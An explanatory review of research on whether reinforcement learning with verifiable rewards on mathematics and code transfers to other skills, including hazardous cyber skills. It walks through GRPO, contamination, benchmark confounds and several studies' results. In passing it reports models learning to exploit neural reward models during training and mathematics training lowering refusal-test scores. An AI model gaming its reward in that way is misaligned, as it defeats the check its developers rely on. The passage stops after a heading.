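# Does reinforcement learning on mathematics and code improve agentic, cyber and scientific skills?

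## What is trained when a model practises mathematics and code, and what counts as transfer?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a stage in the training of large language models. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the better attempts more likely. The main problems used are mathematics questions with a known answer and programming tasks with tests. Developers often report that models trained this way also improve at other tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps or answering science questions. If practice on harmless problems can do that, it might also improve dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems, even if nobody trained the model for them.

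### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers give a neural network an enormous quantity of text and adjust its internal numbers (its weights) so that it assigns a higher probability to the token, a word or piece of a word, that actually comes next. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to pretrain the model underneath its R1 system. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the text consisted of web pages and e-books and contained a substantial amount of mathematics and code.

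Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers train the model to imitate good written answers to a set of questions, so the quality of those answers limits the result. DeepSeek's researchers argue that human-written solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering needed to solve hard problems.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of from written answers. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) replaced the reward model with a function that returns a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise, and named the method RLVR. The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts, consisting of school-level word problems, harder mathematics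 problems, and instructions whose completion a program can check.

Mathematics and code came first because answers in both are easy to check automatically. A program can compare a final number with the reference answer almost instantly, and it can run a submitted function against a set of test cases. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out that developers then need neither preference data nor a reward model. DeepSeek also preferred such checks because its researchers had seen models learn to exploit a neural reward model during training, and an answer key is harder to exploit. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily judge them, and it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because each check took too long.

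### One training step, with numbers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. A training step might start with the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", whose answer is 24.

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the question, say eight. Its output involves chance, so the attempts differ.
2. A checker compares each final answer with 24. Suppose two attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and six are wrong and get 0.
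3. The algorithm standardises the rewards within the group. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.43. Each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, about −0.58.
4. The algorithm changes the weights so that the tokens in the two correct attempts become more probable and those in the six wrong attempts less so, in proportion to the advantages.

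Two mechanisms usually keep step 4 from changing the model too much. The first compares the probability of an attempt under the updated model with its probability under the model that wrote it. Once the ratio of the two leaves a set range, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. The second is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. Developers tune both and sometimes drop the penalty.

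In the basic version, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a muddled line in a correct solution and penalises sound steps that lead up to a mistake. Over a long run, it strengthens whatever appears more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, which may include habits that aren't specific to mathematics. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1-Zero, its version without supervised fine-tuning, for 10,400 steps of 32 questions with 16 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

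Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to a rare success on a question the model nearly always fails, or a rare failure on one it nearly always solves. If only one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65, against +1.73 when two are right. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to leave out the division, and the drawback that this gives less weight to hard questions with a few correct attempts, which may be the ones the model can learn most from.

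If all eight attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to training. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate that this happens in 43% of groups when the model solves a task one time in ten, and in 66% when it solves one in twenty. They therefore gave partial credit, so that an attempt meeting 3 of 12 requirements scores 0.25. With a strict right-or-wrong reward, RLVR needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. DeepSeek's researchers describe their own system similarly, in that pretraining on large amounts of mathematics and code lets the model generate plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning picks out the good ones.

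This is why researchers report two kinds of score. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@N is the share it solves in at least one of N attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, its chance of solving it at least once in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N, and pass@N is the average of that over the test. The two scores can move in opposite directions. If a model solves each of two test problems 30% of the time, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%. If training then raises one problem to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@16 falls to 50%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, observed this combination repeatedly in real models, most of all on mathematics tests.

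### Transfer, forgetting and distance

Transfer is a change, usually a gain, on a kind of task that was not in the training data, and forgetting is a loss on such a task. Both are measured against the *base model*, which is the model before the training stage under study. The base model may already have been fine-tuned. Lambert and colleagues began RLVR from a model that had been through two rounds of fine-tuning, whereas R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* reports a case of forgetting caused by continued pretraining, not RLVR. A small model trained on 400 billion tokens of code solved 25.0% of the problems in a standard programming test. After a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics, it solved 12.2%, the same as before the code training.

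A claim of transfer means little unless we know how much the new task differs from the training task. Code differs only slightly from mathematics, because in both the model gets a complete problem statement, reasons through it and returns a single answer. The new element in code is the programming language.

Going from writing code to working as a terminal agent is a longer step. A terminal agent types commands into a computer, reads the output and chooses its next command, sometimes for hours. It works inside a *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, prompts and control loop. A model's ability to write code carries over directly to this work, but its ability to keep track of a long job and recover from its own mistakes may not.

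Exploit development means turning a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Like ordinary programming, it involves working with code, but the aim is to make software do what its makers never intended. That takes knowledge of memory, permissions and defences that competition problems rarely test. Vulnerability discovery, which means finding the flaw, is a separate skill and arguably closer to debugging. Transfer from mathematics to laboratory biology is the furthest of these examples. The biology test requires knowledge of organisms and reagents and judgement about procedures, and it shares little with mathematics except careful reasoning.

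Within a single subject, tests can also vary in distance from the training tasks. Mehta and colleagues trained on repairs to software repositories and on command-line tasks, then labelled each of their six coding tests by how it differed from that training. One test had the same format as the training tasks, and another had the same format but ran in an unfamiliar harness. The most distant test required building complete software systems, with up to ten hours of working time, and the training data had no tasks of that length.

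Tests of the same kind as the training tasks are usually called *in-domain* and tests of a different kind *out-of-domain*, but these labels can mislead. *DeepSeekMath* counted two English mathematics tests as in-domain and the rest as out-of-domain, although the rest were also mathematics tests, either in Chinese or done with a Python interpreter. Pass@1 on one of the Chinese tests rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. This is transfer by the paper's definition, but most readers would consider the test very similar to the training tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) covers a wider range, from science questions to conversation, and proposes a "Transferability Index" to measure how far gains in one domain carry over to another.

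### What can pass for transfer

A higher score on an unfamiliar test has other possible explanations, and most of them are more mundane.

| What else could have raised the score | Comparison that removes it |
|---|---|
| A larger or newer base model | Score the trained model against its own base model |
| Undisclosed training tasks | Train on a known list of tasks that leaves out the tested skill |
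| Longer reasoning at test time | Give both models the same number of tokens and attempts |
| A better harness | Run both models in the same harness, with a prompt format that suits each |
| Test questions seen in training | Use a test written after the developers collected all their training data |

The base model can affect the results of reinforcement learning, and companies tend to change it along with everything else between releases. Lambert and colleagues list it as a confounding factor in their own experiments. When they ran RLVR from a weaker and a stronger checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at one point in its training), both runs reached the same reward on the training problems, but the one from the stronger checkpoint usually did better on the test. Comparing two commercial models with different amounts of reinforcement learning therefore gives very little evidence of what the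 reinforcement learning did.

When a model's maker keeps the training data private, it is hard to rule out that the model trained on undisclosed tasks. Lambert and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether closed models had trained on their test suite. DeepSeek's researchers present R1-Zero's strong results in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry as evidence of what reinforcement learning can do, but these results are not clear evidence of transfer from mathematics and code, because the reinforcement learning data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 46.5% of them chemistry and 30.7% biology. A cleaner design is to train twice from one base model and vary only the task list. Cheng and colleagues did this with 48,000 mathematics problems, adding 5,000 coding problems in the second run, so any difference between the two models comes from the coding problems or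 from chance.

Longer reasoning is hard to classify, because RLVR itself tends to lengthen a model's answers. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training, and when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, length and score both rose sharply. Repeated attempts also help, as the finished model scored 77.9% on a high-school mathematics competition in one attempt and 86.7% when the researchers combined the answers from several. Giving both models the same token limit is a fair start, though a base model that stops early will not use all its tokens. An evaluator should subtract the effect of extra tokens when asking whether the model has a new skill, but not when asking what it can now do to a computer network.

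Harness effects can be large, but scores can also differ between runs in the same harness. Mehta and colleagues used the same harness for both models on each test. On a test of 113 programming tasks, their base model scored 26.5% when they ran it, compared with a public score of 31.0% in the same harness. A gain of four or five points from a single run on a test of that size could easily be noise.

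The prompt format can cause a similar problem. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model did much worse with the questions in its official chat template, the markers that set out text as a dialogue. Much of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from adjusting to that template, which only brought it up to the score it had reached without a template before that training.

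Wu and colleagues also supply the clearest evidence on leaked test questions. When they gave the same Qwen model only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The figures for Meta's Llama3.1-8B, a model of about the same size, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, from May 2025, the Qwen model's completion rate fell to zero.

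Comparing a model before and after training does not cancel out this contamination, even though both versions have read the same text. Other researchers had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards in training were random, and Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect. They then built a new test from randomly generated arithmetic, on which correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. They infer that training with meaningless rewards had brought out answers that the model memorised in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same contamination pattern in the later Qwen3-8B, but no memorisation effect in the Llama and OLMo models it examined. So part of a measured gain on an old public test may be recall, at least for some model families.

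Few studies apply all five comparisons, but Mehta and colleagues come fairly close. Their trained model differs from its base only by a small set of added weights, they checked every training task for overlap with the tests, and four of the six tests came out after they had collected the training data. Pass@1 rose on all six tests. However, the authors work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks. They also ran each test once, and two of the six baseline scores came from public leaderboards.

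### Hazardous capabilities and thresholds

A hazardous capability is a skill that could help someone cause severe harm, such as attacking computer systems or making biological weapons. The underlying ability may be an ordinary one, such as reading code closely enough to spot a memory error, which is useful both for fixing the error and for breaking in. The hazard depends on how much the model adds to what a person could already do with a search engine and enough time. In their safety statement, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that a user who gets round R1's refusals can obtain dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable.

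A capability threshold is a level of hazardous capability at which a developer's own rules require extra safeguards, such as tighter limits on who may use the model. The developer has to measure the skill to know whether a model has reached the threshold. If practice on mathematics and code changed little else, the list of training tasks would be a reasonable guide to which hazardous skills need measuring after each round of training. With substantial transfer, a model could cross a threshold in a skill that is not on the list.

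## What happens to other skills when a model is trained on mathematics or code alone?

The most direct test is to train an open model on a single subject and compare its performance on many others before and after. Five research groups did this in 2025 and 2026, using models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. They broadly agree that training on mathematics can improve performance on short programming tasks. They disagree about skills further from mathematics, such as science, planning and ordinary conversation, partly because they measured them differently.

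### One model, one subject, twelve tests

Maggie Huan and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model that had only been pretrained, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained with RLVR, using GRPO. The other two were trained with SFT on solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using only solutions with correct answers. The first SFT copy learned from solutions with long written-out reasoning, and the second from shorter, direct solutions.

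The table gives the percentage scores for the base model, the RLVR copy and the SFT copy that learned from long reasoning.

| Test | Subject | Base | RLVR | SFT, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH-500 | School and competition mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
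| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exam questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA | Questions within a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
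| HaluEval | Recognising made-up content | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raised the score on all twelve tests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did almost as well in mathematics and science and slightly better in planning, but it made the model worse at programming and removed most of its ability on the last four tests. In these results, training on the same mathematics problems by trial and error or by imitating worked solutions improved other skills, but imitation also caused a lot of forgetting.

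### The Transferability Index, worked through

Huan and colleagues boil results like these down to one number. The relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the base model's score. The Transferability Index is then:

Index = (average relative gain on the other tests ÷ average relative gain on the mathematics tests) × 100

An index above zero means the skill transferred, and an index of 100 means scores on the other tests rose by the same proportion as mathematics scores. The paper computes one index for the four "other reasoning" tests (GPQA, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench and HeadQA) and another for the four "non-reasoning" tests at the bottom of the table.

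The RLVR copy's relative gains in mathematics are 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 176%. Its gains on the other reasoning tests are 35% on GPQA, 37% on LiveCodeBench, 511% on ACPBench and 7% on HeadQA, an average of 148%. The index is about 84, because 148 is about 84% of 176.

The published table instead has 79.6, which is the ratio of the average gains in percentage points (20.83 / 26.18), so the table seems to mix two versions of the index. The same thing happened with the SFT copy that learned from long reasoning, which has 68.6 in the table but 85.7 by the formula. The other four index values follow the formula. The discrepancy matters because the printed figures put RLVR eleven points ahead of SFT on other reasoning, while the formula puts it about two points behind. The table also gives the average of the four RLVR scores in this group as 60.0, but they average 51.0.

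ACPBench is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because its score started so low that its relative gain is more than ten times that of any other test in the group. Without it, the index drops from 84 to 15 for RLVR and from 86 to slightly below zero for SFT. The advantage of RLVR over SFT therefore becomes clearer, but the amount of transfer is modest. Transfer looks larger in percentage points, with the three remaining tests rising by an average of 9.5 points, or 36% of the 26.2-point gain in mathematics.

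There is also reason to doubt the ACPBench baseline of 10.7, because Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3 for the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base. A gap that large probably comes from the prompt or the scoring, and the base model may have been able to do much of the planning without giving its answers in the expected form. If so, most of the apparent gain in planning came from learning to answer in that form.

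The ratio can also mislead in the other direction. The SFT copy trained on short solutions barely improved at mathematics (its AIME 2024 score rose from 13.0 to 16.0), so the denominator is tiny and its index for other reasoning is 741.5, even though the model is not the best example of transfer. The index is only safe to interpret alongside the raw scores.

### Learning from one's own attempts

In the version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* accepted at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Huan and colleagues now attribute the gap between RLVR and SFT to *on-policy* training, which means training on the model's own attempts. RLVR is on-policy by design, while SFT on another model's solutions is *off-policy* because it trains the student towards text that it would rarely have written itself. In further controlled comparisons added to this version, on-policy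 training gave better transfer whether the training signal came from rewards or from supervised learning.

If that holds up, the reward is not what protects other skills, and a developer could protect them similarly well with supervised training on a model's own output.

Measurements of how much each copy had changed fit this account. KL divergence measures how differently two models assign probabilities to the next token, and it is zero when they agree exactly. On IFEval, which does not test mathematics, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 for the RLVR copy and 0.283 for the SFT copy trained on short solutions. In one example, the researchers asked for an email resigning from a job. In the RLVR copy's reply, 14 tokens differed in rank from what the base model would have preferred, compared with 158 in an SFT copy's reply. Those 158 included "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which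 people often say when they are stuck on a mathematics problem.

Huan and colleagues also measured how far each copy's internal activity had moved from the base model's, but this evidence is less convincing. In mathematics, the RLVR copy had moved less than half as far as the SFT copy with long reasoning (8.5 against 19.2). On the non-reasoning tests, the two had moved almost equally far (36.9 and 38.2), yet the RLVR copy averaged 53.2% on those tests and the SFT copy 21.1%. The measure therefore did not pick up whatever caused the forgetting.

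### The same mathematics, two models, opposite results

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues reused the mathematics problems from the Huan study and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests). Each RLVR run had 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, or about 1.6 million attempts in total. A second Qwen run added 5,000 coding problems.

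| Test | Qwen base | Qwen, maths | Qwen, maths and code | Gemma base | Gemma, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| MATH-500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| DELTA (simulation code) | 11.4 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| GPQA | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
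| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| HeadQA | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36.7 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Science | 42.2 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 36.7 | 32.5 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 61.1 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 29.4 | 21.0 | 24.7 | 27.3 | 25.6 |
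| WildGuardTest | 74.0 | 66.3 | 70.6 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

The fourteen rows below the two mathematics rows test other skills. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen improved on eight of these tests and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. The two models moved in opposite directions on eight tests. For example, Qwen improved at planning and got worse on a test of calling software tools, while Gemma did the reverse. With the OMEGA mathematics test replacing OlympiadBench, the Transferability Index is about 20 for Qwen and −34 for Gemma. In the Huan study, the index was 84 for the same Qwen base model trained on the same problems.

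Gemma learned much less mathematics, though, gaining 2.0 points on MATH-500 and 2.5 on AIME 2024, where Qwen gained 11.9 and 18.8. Many of its other changes are only a point or two, and the table has no error ranges, so some of the disagreements in direction are probably due to chance. The changes of eight or nine points in tool use and in common sense about time are harder to explain by chance.

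Adding code to Qwen's training raised its score on AIME 2024 from 33.1 to 46.2 and on CodeContests from 23.6 to 30.2, but hardly changed its score on LiveCodeBench (from 35.3 to 36.7). Coding practice therefore seems to have helped with mathematics more than with some coding tests. Both runs used the same number of attempts, so extra training can't explain the difference, but chance could, since the comparison rests on one run of each kind.

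The losses form a clearer pattern. Every RLVR model in the table became worse at following precise instructions and scored lower on both tests of refusing harmful requests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. Qwen lost about eight points on each refusal test after training on mathematics. Fewer refusals make a model's hazardous knowledge easier to get at, even if the model has learned nothing new.

SFT again did more damage than RLVR, and the effect again depended on the starting model. The SFT copy of Qwen beat both RLVR copies on AIME 2024 (63.0) and GPQA (56.1), but its scores fell to 18.8 on LiveCodeBench and 4.1 on tool use. The SFT copy of Gemma got worse on all fourteen tests outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the training solutions may have suited Qwen better because they came from a Qwen model. Both SFT copies scored zero on the Science test and on HaluEval. A complete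 loss of knowledge is unlikely, because Qwen's GPQA score rose by almost 14 points in the same training. More plausibly, the answers were in a form that the scoring rejects or ran past the length limit.

### Eighteen existing models, then three controlled runs

Most open reasoning models come from mixed training recipes, and their developers test them on the subjects they were trained on. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined how such models perform on other subjects. They found 466 candidates on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, confirmed that 31 had gone through reinforcement learning, and kept the 12 that had public training data and a base model that could already follow basic instructions. Adding larger variants and one extra model brought the total to 18. They compared each model with its base model on 16 tests of mathematics, code, medicine, law, finance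 and fact-checking.

On average, Pass@1 rose by 2.87 points on tests in the domain a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points on other tests. Results varied widely between models. DeepScaleR-1.5B, which trained only on mathematics, gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere. Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, which trained on code with almost no outside data, gained 30.12 points in its own domain and lost 23.31 outside it.

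If the published averages are simple means over 18 models, that one model accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.87 points gained and 1.3 of the 3.19 points lost. The typical model probably gained and lost less than the averages suggest. Within each model's score, tests with more questions carry more weight, so the out-of-domain figure depends partly on which large tests the researchers included.

To isolate the effect of the subject, Hu and colleagues then trained their own three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating R1's output. Each copy got 40,000 problems from one subject, either mathematics, code, or what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, with the same algorithm and settings. They removed overlaps between the training problems and the tests.

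Training on either mathematics or code improved performance on the other, but didn't reliably help with law, finance or medicine. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. A mathematics or programming problem has a fixed sequence of logical steps and an exact notation, whereas a legal question may depend on a long document, conflicting evidence or the interpretation of a phrase. The pattern held when they switched to another training algorithm, trained for twice as long, and started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

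Oddly, training on the knowledge-intensive problems did improve mathematics and code, but it did not transfer well among law, finance and medicine. Structure alone doesn't explain that asymmetry well. It would make sense if mathematics and code were easy to improve in these models, whatever the training material.

### When almost any practice helps

Two further studies had similar results. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, a separate team, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), built GURU, a training collection with six kinds of problem: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output, or the input that produced a given output, without running it) and questions about tables. They trained copies of two raw pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems each from a single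 domain, and tested every copy on 13 tasks.

Performance on mathematics, code and science improved after training in other domains. Performance on logic, simulation and table questions improved meaningfully only after training on the same kind of question. The pattern was very similar for both model sizes. The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining, since mathematics, code and science are common in pretraining text and the other three are not.

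The simulation result is the most surprising, because working out what a program does seems so close to writing one. Similarity of subject is evidently a poor guide to transfer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found that removing easy and noisy problems from the training data raised scores within a domain but reduced transfer to others, so transfer depends on which problems a developer picks as well as on the subject. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the best average over the 13 tasks, which will make every run look somewhat better than it would on fresh tests.

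Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether the training prompts need to be mathematics. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, scored by an answer checker. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, scored by a reward model that was not given correct answers.

| Test | Base | Mathematics with checker | Conversation with reward model |
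|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME (average of 2024 to 2026) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 44.1 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| GPQA | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the HumanEval score by more than 24 points, the largest apparent transfer from mathematics to code in any of these studies. But training on chat with a reward model raised it by almost as much, and also matched mathematics training on MATH-500. Among the mathematics and code tests in the table, the model trained on mathematics led by more than a point only on AIME (2.6 points) and MBPP (4.7 points). Most of the gain in code therefore can't be specific to mathematics and must come from something the two kinds of training share.

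One possible explanation is that a raw pretrained model isn't yet in the habit of answering questions properly, and any sensible reinforcement learning teaches it to. The study partly supports this, because about 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain in mathematics and code. Yin and colleagues argue that the training changed the model more deeply. They sorted the errors on MATH-500 and found that only 1.8% of the base model's responses had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer, so fixing the format could not have produced the eight-point gain. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. Their argument is fair for mathematics but weaker for HumanEval, where the gain was three times as large.

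Training on mathematics did not change the model's GPQA score. A copy trained on checkable questions from the web, mostly in science and engineering, fell to 38.9, and the copy trained on conversation gained 5.6 points. GPQA's main subset has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a gain of 5.6 points is eleven questions. None of these changes is firm evidence that training helped or hurt.

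### Why the studies disagree

The starting model seems to matter most. Huan and colleagues, Yin and colleagues and the GURU team all used raw pretrained models and found broad gains from narrow practice. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded raw models and found an average loss outside the training domain. In the October 2026 experiment, the raw model (Qwen) had more gains than losses, while the instruction-tuned model (Gemma) had more losses than gains. Qwen's score on CoQA, a test of conversational reading, rose from 11.8 to 53.6 after mathematics practice. Gemma scored 52.3 before any of this training. CoQA measures how closely a model's words match a short reference answer. Competition problems are unlikely to have taught Qwen to read conversations, so much of its gain may come from how it words its answers.

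This explanation isn't proven. Qwen and Gemma also differ in maker, size and pretraining data, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. The GURU team also guarded against the problem by training each copy until its scores levelled off and checking the result on a 32-billion-parameter model that was better at following instructions from the start. Some cross-domain gain remained.

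The choice of tests explains another part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues tested out-of-domain skills mostly in law, finance and medicine, while Huan and colleagues tested them mostly in science, code and planning. On similar tests, the findings are closer than the headline claims. Mathematics practice raised scores on HeadQA's healthcare questions by 2.6 points in the Huan study. In the later study, it raised Qwen's score by 0.9 points and lowered Gemma's by 0.5. These results fit with the failure to transfer to medicine reported in *Breaking Barriers*. Every team found some benefit in code, ranging from 24 points on HumanEval's short exercises to almost nothing for Gemma on LiveCodeBench.

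Relative gains exaggerate improvement on tests with low baselines. One such test accounts for the drop in the Transferability Index from 84 to 15. Low baselines also inflate the index's denominator, the average gain in mathematics, about 90% of which comes from the two AIME tests. Gains in percentage points can understate improvement on tests with high baselines, since ten points near a test's ceiling may be a much bigger achievement than ten points from a low score.

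The measured gain depends even on the settings used to generate answers. Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen on GPQA under two set-ups, which differed in the limit on answer length and the amount of randomness. In their main table, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 47.3%, a gain of 4.9 points. In their study of repeated attempts, it rose from 36.7% to 46.0%, a gain of 9.3 points. The base model's score differed by 5.7 points between the two set-ups, and the trained model's by only 1.3. Differences in settings therefore also affect comparisons of gains between papers.

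The amount of training also matters when comparing the two studies. Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues started from the same model, with almost the same GPQA and LiveCodeBench scores, but the first team's model reached 55.7% on AIME 2024 and the second team's reached 33.1%. The gains in other skills are much closer when divided by the gain in mathematics. For each point gained on AIME 2024, GPQA rose by 0.35 points in the first study and 0.26 in the second, and LiveCodeBench rose by 0.26 and 0.31. These are rough figures from two runs, but they suggest that, for this model, a quarter to a third of a point of transfer per point of competition mathematics is a better summary than either paper's main claim.

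Model size has made little difference so far. The GURU pattern was nearly the same at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the Hu team saw the same limits at 1.5 and 3 billion.

### From small open models to frontier ones

Outsiders can run controlled comparisons on small open models that they cannot run on a commercial system. The results show that narrow training can improve or weaken skills that were not trained, and that the list of training tasks does not predict which skills will change. They also give good reason to expect a model to keep more of its other skills when it learns from its own attempts than when it imitates another model.

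The effect may be a different size in commercial models. Yin and colleagues used about 61,000 attempts per run and Cheng and colleagues about 1.6 million, compared with the 5.3 million that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero in 2025. Companies also train on many domains at once, and practice in a neglected domain is an obvious remedy for forgetting. The losses in single-subject experiments may therefore never appear in a commercial model, while the gains could add up.

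Many of the tests also cannot measure a gain in frontier models. The small models started at around 40% on GPQA, whereas Hu and colleagues cite 93.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and newer models have since scored higher. That leaves very little room to measure any transfer.

Extrapolation is unreliable even within one small model. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of their Qwen runs, then continued training to step 350 to test them. The curves held for mathematics, but the forecasts for coding and planning were noticeably worse, even though only the amount of training had changed.

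If the GURU team is right that cross-domain practice mainly helps with subjects that are common in pretraining, a frontier model might transfer skills more widely than any model in these studies, because its pretraining included far more text on every subject. That would include subjects such as computer security, where the small models had little knowledge to build on. This is plausible, but none of the five experiments tests it.

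## Why would practice on one kind of problem change performance on another?

When small open models were trained on mathematics, their scores in programming, planning and conversation also changed, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. Researchers have three main explanations.

- **New skills.** Reinforcement learning teaches general habits, such as planning, checking and backtracking, that help with any hard problem.
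- **Reweighting.** Reinforcement learning teaches little that is new. It makes the model use more often the methods it could already produce.
- **Low disturbance.** A model that learns from its own attempts changes less than one that imitates somebody else's answers, so it keeps more of its other skills.

The low-disturbance account mostly explains why some training causes less forgetting, so it is compatible with either of the others. The remaining dispute is whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or reweights ones the base model already has. The main way to test this is to give the base model hundreds of attempts at each problem and see which problems it can already solve.

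### The base model already checks its work

Many researchers thought reinforcement learning had created the self-correction in R1's answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the same behaviour in models that had only been pretrained. They sampled 2,048 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to the hardest questions from the AIME 2024 competition.

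One question gives the number of residents of a town who own each of four items and asks how many own all four. In one sampled answer, the model, which had not been trained with reinforcement learning, calculated a negative number of residents, wrote that this was impossible and started again. Its second attempt led to a contradiction, and its third gave the correct answer, 73.

In the solution's last calculation, the model used 1,924 for a sum that is really 2,024 and 805 for one that is really 905, and the two errors cancelled out. A lucky answer like this is not surprising among 2,048 attempts. Still, the solution does include checking and restarting, and Yue and colleagues cite three other studies that trace reflective behaviour in reasoning models back to their base models. Checking and backtracking are therefore not enough to support the new-skills account without evidence that trained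 models solve problems they could not solve before training.

### Better in one attempt, worse in 256

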